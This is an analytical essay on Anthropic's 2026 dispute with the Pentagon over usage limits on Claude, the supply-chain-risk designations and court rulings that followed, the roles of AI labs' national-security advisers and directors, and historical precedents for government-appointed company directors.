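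Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human oversight. Amodei thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that might no longer apply as the models improve.

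The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. On January 9 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on February 24 he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

An episode in January had added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Amodei, took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

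Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act would imply that it was too important to do without. The Pentagon did depend heavily on Claude, as Anthropic had until recently provided the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

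### February 27

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He also barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, a military contractor and one of Anthropic's main investors.

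That night OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement too ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic rejected. The limits OpenAI published relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, along with technical safeguards it would run itself.

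Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. He conceded that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Amodei first reacted more angrily, in a memo to employees that later leaked. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He thought the administration disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its two limits. Anthropic then published his apology for the memo's tone, along with an offer to keep supplying its models to the military.

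The negotiations had not quite ended either. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and they have fared differently in court.

| Measure | Legal test or scope | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Covered the whole government | Blocked on August 27 |
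| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Covered all business with Anthropic | Blocked on August 27 |
| Designation under section 3252 of Title 10 | Risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system | Struck down on August 27 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny its function | Upheld on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

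The Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time that the Pentagon had never publicly designated a company under section 3252. The 2018 law had been used publicly only once, in 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss software company.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in late March and ruled for the company on most of its claims in August. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the company had given undisputed evidence that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down, or see what users ask it. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force.

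The second lawsuit went to the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic's inability to switch Claude off remotely did not matter much, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon will need new versions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

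The two rulings don't formally conflict, since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they give very different accounts of why the Pentagon acted, and the more detailed evidence supports Lin's. Michael's email of March 4 is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could also make a similar argument about any other lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, it will give the Pentagon much more influence over OpenAI's contract terms than a single friendly director could.

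On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request has become public.

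Claude is therefore still barred from the Pentagon's systems, while civilian agencies may use it and contractors may do other business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days, by early September. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 10 that 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. The company says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

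### What did Anthropic's advisers do?

None of Anthropic's council members played a visible part in the dispute. Lin's account of the talks draws on three months of emails, meetings and contract drafts. She names Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, on Anthropic's side, but no council member or trustee. No prominent report has described a council member mediating, publicly taking a side or resigning.

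The go-betweens described in news reports are investors. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were rushing to limit the damage. An industry group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI also wrote a letter expressing concern about such designations, without naming Anthropic.

Some council members had good reasons to stay out of public view. Shanahan was on the board of the defense contractor Leidos when he joined the council. If he was still there in February, Hegseth had just ordered one company Shanahan served to stop doing business with another. Blunt had a similar tie to Nightwing. These ties weaken the access claim, because the advisers with the best Pentagon contacts often have other business there, which they could put at serious risk by using those contacts against the department's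 wishes.

Richard Fontaine's role is unknown. As a trustee he had no authority over the contract, and the public record of the dispute doesn't show whether Amodei asked for his advice. At a March 10 event held by Fontaine's think tank, CNAS, its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, called the designation contradictory because the military had used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Think tank staff speak for themselves, so Scharre's comment is only a hint of what Fontaine thought.

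In mid-February, two weeks before the deadline, Fontaine and the other two members of the Trust appointed Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House, to Anthropic's board. This gave the company another link to the administration's side of politics, but it didn't prevent the designation either.

This dispute should lower our confidence that such appointments protect a lab, but one case can't settle the matter. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50 percent chance that the council gave Anthropic real protection, enough to head off six in ten disputes like this one. After seeing a dispute that nobody headed off, they should lower that chance to about 29 percent (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1)).

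The calculation also leaves out any help that made the outcome less bad. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and on April 17 Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. A former senator or a former deputy director of the CIA could have helped arrange that meeting with a phone call without outsiders knowing. But by then Anthropic had a new model that the government badly wanted, which is probably enough to explain the invitation.

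### Did Anthropic give ground before it refused?

Anthropic's refusal looks like strong evidence against the influence claim. If the council was supposed to get Anthropic to follow the government's wishes, it failed on the one occasion when those wishes were public, specific and backed by threats.

Anthropic's earlier concessions complicate this a little. When Anthropic made its first exceptions for government agencies in June 2024, it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Fontaine joined the Trust and the council began work between June 2024 and January 2026. The council's members include Dave Luber, a former executive director of Cyber Command, which carries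 out offensive cyber operations.

If the advisers did affect Anthropic's policy, they most likely did so here. But Anthropic also won its Pentagon contract in this period, and the Pentagon could have asked for the change itself. The two policies may also differ less than they seem, because a lawful military operation need not count as "malicious".

It is also unclear that the council's members wanted Anthropic to give way. Many people with the same background thought the Pentagon was wrong.

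### The former officials who objected

On March 5, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House armed services committees about the threatened designation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter. Eight of the signers were retired generals or admirals:

- Michael Hayden, who led the CIA and, before that, the NSA
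- William Owens, a retired Navy admiral
- Donald Arthur, Donald Guter, Charles Harr and Mark Montgomery, also from the Navy
- Robert Felderman and Randy Manner, from the Army

The signers included two former secretaries of the Navy, Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro, and a former secretary of the Air Force, F. Whitten Peters. Others included former officials of the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as law professors, civil liberties advocates and the president of a teachers' union.

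The signers argued that Congress had created the designation to keep out foreign adversaries, and that using it on an American company was a "category error". They thought Anthropic's two limits had broad public support and were consistent with the laws of war and the Fourth Amendment. They also wanted Congress, rather than a contract dispute, to settle the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also complained that a private company should not be setting these limits, so the signers were closer to its position on this point than they may have intended.

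None of the thirteen officials with posts at OpenAI or Anthropic signed the letter. If Anthropic's advisers had signed, it would have looked like lobbying, so their absence doesn't show that they disagreed with it.

Two other signers did have a financial link to the company. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First, a political organization that favors AI regulation. Anthropic had announced a $20 million donation to the group's advocacy arm three weeks earlier. They may well have signed without the donation, but Congress would have been right to take it into account.

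Former officials supported Anthropic in court too. Leon Panetta, who led both the CIA and the Pentagon under Barack Obama, filed a brief with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A group of former senior national security officials filed another, calling the designation a pretext for punishing the company. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) names eight members of that group, including John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department. It names none of Anthropic's advisers or trustees.

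In March, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a supporting brief together. For the April brief, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only the former secretaries. The retired officers may have feared reprisals, as others told the court they did in Senator Kelly's case, but the reason could equally be mundane, such as a deadline.

The same docket lists only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. The filings show that a background in defense or intelligence is a poor guide to whether someone will side with the administration. Former officials who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to write, though, so the imbalance doesn't mean that nearly all former officials opposed him.

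### Nakasone's objection

Nakasone criticized the designation on March 2, at an Aspen Institute conference in California, one day before Hegseth formally signed it. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* reported that he found the weekend's exchanges hard to listen to and thought the decision was "just not right". He warned that labeling even one American AI company a risk could undo the Pentagon's decades of work to build trust in Silicon Valley.

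Nakasone openly criticized the Pentagon while it was fighting Senator Kelly, another retired officer, in court over Kelly's public statements. This is good evidence that Nakasone does not simply repeat the administration's line.

His remarks look less independent when compared with OpenAI's position. The company had said publicly over the same weekend that Anthropic should not be designated. OpenAI stood to gain business if a rival was excluded, but it could also be the next target, so a director looking after OpenAI's interests might have said much the same.

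On surveillance, Nakasone also argued that the public needs to trust the government to use AI within the law, and he explained whom he meant: "us being the National Security Agency, our intelligence community". He had been retired for two years, and people often say "we" about a former workplace, so one word shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, this is the most direct public sign that he continues to see such questions as the NSA does, which is the first premise of the influence claim.

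His requests were moderate. He wanted surveillance to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and certain executive orders, and he wanted lawmakers to think harder about how to monitor military uses of AI. Axios did not report whether he thought Anthropic had been right to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

### The NSA used Claude Mythos anyway

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the NSA started using a newer, more powerful version. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Within weeks, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA were deploying it, and the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let other agencies do the same. Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA to help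 it use the model.

The NSA's use is more striking than a civilian agency's would be because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The phase-out period explains why some military users kept the Claude models they already had. Senator Mark Kelly pointed out to a Pentagon official, in remarks his office published, that troops had used Claude in combat operations against Iran since February 28, the day after Trump's order. A military at war can't replace such a tool immediately. But the phase-out doesn't explain why the NSA would adopt a new model from a supplier it was supposed to be dropping.

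The government was split over Anthropic for months. In early September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not fully aligned on the company. Comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led a Pentagon official to restate the ban.

Even the Defense Department had no single preference that an adviser could have represented at Anthropic. Hegseth wanted the company to accept his terms or leave, while the NSA wanted Anthropic's best model.

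Nothing public shows that Luber, who came to the council from the NSA, encouraged Anthropic to help the agency, though he is the obvious person to have done so. Mythos could find flaws in software that the NSA either defends or attacks, so the agency hardly needed a former colleague to tell it that the model was worth having. This somewhat weakens the access claim. Anthropic kept its connection to part of the security establishment during the worst dispute in its history, most likely because it had a better product.

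### What does OpenAI's agreement show about Nakasone?

OpenAI had a former NSA director on its board and Anthropic did not, but there are several problems with using this difference to explain why OpenAI said yes to the Pentagon and Anthropic said no.

Two labs with no known director like Nakasone also agreed. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before OpenAI did, and Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. Nakasone's presence on OpenAI's board is therefore probably not the main reason it agreed. Anthropic's refusal was the unusual decision, and Amodei's long-held views on surveillance and autonomous weapons explain it better than the makeup of the company's board does.

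OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025. If Amodei was right that political support affected how the Pentagon treated the two companies, a donor would have helped OpenAI more than a retired general who criticized the administration three days later.

The agreement wording that OpenAI published required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and an executive order on intelligence gathering. Nakasone gave nearly the same list on stage that Monday. He may have suggested the wording or been repeating it. Any intelligence lawyer would produce that list too, so the overlap is only a weak hint that he was involved.

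If Nakasone had been serving his old agency, we would expect the NSA to benefit from the deal, but the amended agreement left it out. He may have argued against this and lost, or seen it as a sensible way to calm the public. The exclusion may also have been temporary, since the contract allows for a later change.

Nakasone's lobbying ban had ended a few weeks before the agreement, so he was free to help with it. The timing is probably a coincidence, because it was set by Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, and no public evidence shows that Nakasone contacted the Pentagon about the agreement.

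Nakasone could also have influenced how much OpenAI asked for. The company might have held out for firmer limits, as Anthropic did, but Nakasone, who had run the NSA, could have assured the board that existing law was protection enough. Most directors would find it hard to argue with him about that. This is the most plausible way for him to have mattered, and the only sign of it in the contract would be the absence of stricter terms. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its board discussed the agreement before signing, or whether Nakasone took part.

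## How does a government-chosen director differ?

OpenAI chose Nakasone itself. Nothing public suggests that a government body approved him, and none can dismiss him. At some other companies, the US government appoints directors, approves the company's candidates or holds a veto over certain decisions. A director whom the government appoints or approves can have a legal duty to it and a channel for reporting to it, but Nakasone is not known to have either.

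A single board seat has seldom given the government control of a company. The government has gained more control from vetoes and from arrangements that gave directors it had approved a majority on the board.

### Directors appointed by the president

Congress chartered the Union Pacific Railroad in 1862 to build part of the first line across the continent, and helped pay for it with land and loans. The president appointed two directors to watch over this investment, and from 1864 he appointed five of the twenty. These government directors could not own stock in the railroad. Every committee had to include at least one of them, and they had to answer the interior secretary's questions about the company's management and the progress of the work.

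These terms were good for finding out what the company was doing, but they did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, one of the worst of the century. The railroad's insiders hired Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they also owned, and paid it inflated prices. The other fifteen directors could outvote the five government directors every time, and at least one of the five had a reason not to object. James Brooks, a congressman and government director, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares, held in his son-in-law's name, and the House censured him in 1873.

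In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a privately owned satellite monopoly. Communications companies such as AT&T elected six of its fifteen directors, other stockholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, expected the president's three appointees to hold the balance of power. They would have held it whenever the other two groups voted as opposing blocs, since neither bloc had the eight votes needed for a majority. If the two groups agreed, they could outvote the president's appointees twelve to three.

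The three directors did not work for the president after he appointed them. The attorney general held that their posts were private, and Schrader found some sign that Congress had meant them to owe their duties to the company. Comsat had to send the president and Congress a detailed report every year and notify the State Department when it began business negotiations with a foreign country.

The US president's appointees to Comsat's board probably never held the balance of power, which matters only when votes are close. *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (Safely and Seavey, 1984) records the recollections of Comsat's corporate secretary, who prepared its board meetings. Breslow said that the board worked by consensus and that managers usually settled objections before a vote. One of the few recorded dissents he remembered, over a partnership with IBM, came from a Comsat executive. He mentioned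 the president's appointees only when explaining how the seats were divided. They could still have influenced decisions privately before the meetings.

AT&T also had three directors on Comsat's board at first, and Breslow gave them a much larger part in the company's history. European telephone authorities doubted that they should deal with Comsat until AT&T told them it would use the satellites. AT&T mattered because it was going to be the main customer, and its three board votes added little to its influence.

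The government's influence on Comsat also came mostly from outside the board. In 1963 the Federal Communications Commission approved a $600,000 loan to the company but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design. Comsat complained that the commission was doing the directors' job.

Presidents do not seem to have used the seats to give orders. A list of pending nominees at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library includes Edward David, a former White House science adviser; Frederick Donner, a former chairman of General Motors; and George Meany, the head of the country's largest labor federation. It is hard to imagine all three following the same instructions from the White House.

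### Foreign-owned defense contractors

The government relies on chosen directors most heavily at contractors that do secret work and have foreign owners. A foreign owner might otherwise see classified information or interfere with the work. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, found about 400 companies with these safeguards, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. The usual arrangement works as follows:

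1. The company tells the Pentagon's industrial security agency about a foreign investment. The agency looks at the investor's country, the size of the stake and the secrets involved. Owning 5 percent of the company or 10 percent of its votes is an important threshold, but doesn't decide the matter.
2. If the agency sees a risk, the company must accept safeguards or lose its permission to do classified work.
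3. The company's owners nominate **outside directors**, and the agency approves or rejects them. They must be US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company. Most are former military or intelligence officials.
4. The directors and senior managers with clearances form a security committee. It reports to the agency on security failures, changes in leadership and planned mergers.
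5. The foreign owner may also have **inside directors** to represent it. They must not hold clearances, and they may not see or influence classified work.

If a foreign owner controls the company and the work is especially sensitive, the Pentagon may require **proxy holders** as well. These are American citizens, also approved by the agency, who vote the owner's shares on almost everything and elect the board, including themselves. The owner keeps a say over a few matters, such as mergers and bankruptcy, but may not give the proxy holders instructions. Even social contact between them requires a written report. Verstein counted 76 companies with proxy holders.

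People in these posts often have careers like Nakasone's, but their legal position is very different. Their agreements are meant to override the duties that state law normally gives directors. Outside directors must carry out those duties "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest". Verstein points out that, in theory, they would have to accept an enormous cost to the company for a tiny gain in security. Nakasone must put OpenAI's mission first on safety and security questions, and he may consider national security only as part of that mission.

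Outside directors are also very hard to remove, because the company needs the agency's consent. A former senior official at the agency could not recall a single removal in five years. This protects directors who stand up to a foreign owner, but also bad ones. People in the industry told Verstein about a retired general or admiral who could not use a laptop, and another whose jargon only his longtime assistant could translate.

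Verstein judged the safeguards' effect on security to be mixed, though they do seem to keep owners at a distance. In one case, a court accepted that a foreign parent company was not liable for its contractor's wrongdoing, partly because the safeguards left the parent with too little influence.

Sprint, then one of the largest American phone companies, accepted a lighter version in 2013, when the Japanese company SoftBank bought control of it. Sprint agreed to have a government-approved security director and appointed Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to oversee compliance with the security agreement. The government kept the strongest powers for itself, including the right to approve certain suppliers of network equipment, because officials were worried about Chinese equipment.

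SoftBank is now a major investor in OpenAI, but OpenAI is not known to have a director appointed under such an agreement. Nothing suggests that Nakasone is one, and he joined the board well before SoftBank acquired most of its stake.

### US Steel and Intel

In 2025 the government tried a more direct form of control at US Steel. President Trump allowed Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, to buy it on condition that the government receive a "golden share". The law firm Cravath described this as a single share that carries extraordinary rights but cannot be sold and pays nothing. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global had not seen such a structure in the United States before.

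The share lets the president appoint one director. It also gives him a veto over a list of decisions, which an Associated Press story in the Butler Eagle summarized. They include:

- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs abroad
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- buying competing businesses in the United States

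The veto belongs to Trump personally while he is president, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). It then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Lux Capital, an investment firm, cited a New York Times report that the president can also approve or reject U.S. Steel's other independent directors.

In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) put David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, on the company's board but let William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, exercise the veto. Both keep these roles only while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

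The companies had announced that the government would appoint an "independent" director. Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a serving official of the government, which also holds the veto. He is on US Steel's board to represent the government, whereas Christiano, also a government employee on a company's board, must stay out of government matters that involve OpenAI.

The veto was useful to the government before Shapiro joined the board. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company that Trump would use his rights to block the plan. Trump did not name a director until two months later.

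By contrast, the government has a large stake in Intel but almost no formal power over it. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker. It received no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most questions. Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks earlier, before the government owned any shares.

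| Post or right | Who appoints | Whom the holder must serve | What the holder can veto | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific's government directors | President | The government, judging by their title | Nothing without other votes | Answers to the interior secretary's questions |
| Comsat's presidential directors | President, with Senate consent | The company | Nothing without other votes | The company's annual report |
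| Outside director at a foreign-owned contractor | Owners, with Pentagon approval | The national interest | Whatever a majority of the board can block | Security committee's reports |
| Proxy holder at a foreign-owned contractor | Owners at first, then the other proxy holders, with Pentagon approval | The national interest | Most decisions, acting together | Security committee's reports |
| Sprint's security director (Mullen) | Sprint, with government approval | The company, while overseeing the security agreement | No public veto of his own | Compliance with the agreement |
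| US Steel's government director (Shapiro) | President | The company, while employed by the government | Nothing without other votes | Terms unpublished |
| US Steel's golden share (Kimmitt) | President | The government | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other listed decisions | Terms unpublished |
| Intel stake | No one | Not applicable | Almost nothing | What other stockholders learn |
| OpenAI director and SSC member (Nakasone) | OpenAI | OpenAI and its mission | A model release, if most of the SSC agrees | No known reports from him |
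| Anthropic's advisory council | Anthropic | No director's duty | Nothing | No known reports from it |

The US Steel entries are incomplete because, as the law firm Weil noted, the security agreement behind the golden share is not public. Shapiro may have duties to report to the Commerce Department that outsiders can't see.

### Does a government seat always bring control?

The record contradicts this view, at least for a single seat, most simply because the other directors can outvote one member. If the government had held one of the seven seats on Anthropic's board in February 2026, and the other six directors had supported Amodei, its director would have lost six to one. The Pentagon would have learned Anthropic's plans earlier, but it would still have had to threaten the company to change them.

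Directors can also hold a seat while knowing very little about the company. At 317 of the companies Verstein studied, inside directors represent a foreign owner but are not allowed to learn about classified work, even when they need to know about it to understand the company's risks. The government designed those seats to be weak, but managers who distrusted a government director could get a similar result informally by settling important questions before the board met.

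How much a government-chosen director sees and decides also depends on how much the board leaves to managers. Comsat's directors started out approving even small purchases, and as late as the 1970s managers needed the board's permission to spend more than $100,000. By the mid-1980s the limit was $5 million. Directors had gone from seeing nearly everything the company bought to seeing much less of it. At a lab, a government director might never vote on a model's refusal rate or a contract with the Pentagon, because managers normally handle such things.

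Even a government that chooses the whole board may not control the company. During the Second World War, the government seized General Dyestuff, a chemical company with German ties. It removed 80 percent of the directors, including the company's president, Ernst Halbach, whom it considered a front for the enemy. The new managers knew too little about dyes, and the company struggled. The government's appointees then brought Halbach back as a consultant. He was soon running the company in practice and earning more than its chief executive.

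This may be the most useful precedent for a frontier lab. Few people know how to train the most capable models, and many of those who do could quickly find work elsewhere. A government that replaced a lab's directors would still depend on the researchers, who might leave or refuse to cooperate.

The president appointed all the members of Comsat's first board, who served until the company had sold shares and held its first stockholders' meeting. Breslow had heard that one of them, the head of a Chicago bank, insisted that his own bank keep Comsat's stock records, and narrowly won. Breslow, who had to work with the result, called it a disaster. Like Brooks at Union Pacific, this director apparently used a government appointment to help his own business.

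Veto power doesn't always lead to much interference. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, and appointed two directors with the right to veto the board's decisions. It promised to use the veto only on questions such as foreign and military policy, and by most accounts the directors never used it, though managers may have avoided proposing anything that would have provoked one.

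But government-approved directors can be very powerful when they fill most of the board, see more information than the owner's representatives and are hard to dismiss. Verstein found that they held a majority at 68 percent of the companies and every seat at another 19 percent. Even then, their main job is to stop a foreign owner from interfering with secret work, not to tell the company what to build.

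A single director may also have more influence than his one vote gives him if the government holds other powers over the company. US Steel's other directors know that Shapiro works in the same department as the official who can veto a plant closure, so they have good reason to ask him what the department would accept before they make a plan. But this influence comes from the veto, and he would have nearly as much if he attended meetings only as an observer.

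Such a director is in an awkward position because the government and the stockholders may want different things. Elson (2017), a corporate governance scholar, called the position "precarious" and thought government directors were bad for their colleagues and for investors. The contractors' agreements address this conflict openly by putting the national interest first. Shapiro has no comparable public instruction, so it is unclear what he should do if closing a plant would be good for US Steel but bad for the administration.

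### Could the government get a seat at OpenAI or Anthropic?

In early June 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of such companies. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) noted that there was no legal mechanism for the president's plan.

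Trump returned to the idea in a TIME interview published on October 1. He said he would not nationalize the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, added that OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5 percent in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion.

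Neither Trump's answer nor the reported offer, as Stan describes it, included a board seat. Ordinary shares would not provide one at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, and the Trust and the founders control Anthropic's board elections.

To get a board seat, the government would need a special class of shares, a contract or the cooperation of those who already choose the directors. A golden share would be the obvious model. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve such a share, so Nakasone would have a vote on whether the government, his former employer, got a seat.

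A veto like the one at US Steel could matter more than the board seat. At an AI lab, it might cover sales of a powerful model abroad, the location of data centers or a merger with a foreign company. These would resemble the powers on the US Steel list, which mostly stop the company from leaving the country or shrinking.

A veto can only block changes, but in February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to make a change. The government could still have used a veto as leverage, for example by blocking a foreign data center until Anthropic agreed. That would have been slower and more private than the pressure it actually used. A veto that also covered changes to the company's usage policies could have stopped Anthropic from adding restrictions later.

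Even a stake without special rights would change the government's interests. The government would profit when the lab's shares rose, while its agencies tested the lab's models and decided which companies could supply the Pentagon. If it owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI, whoever sat on either board.
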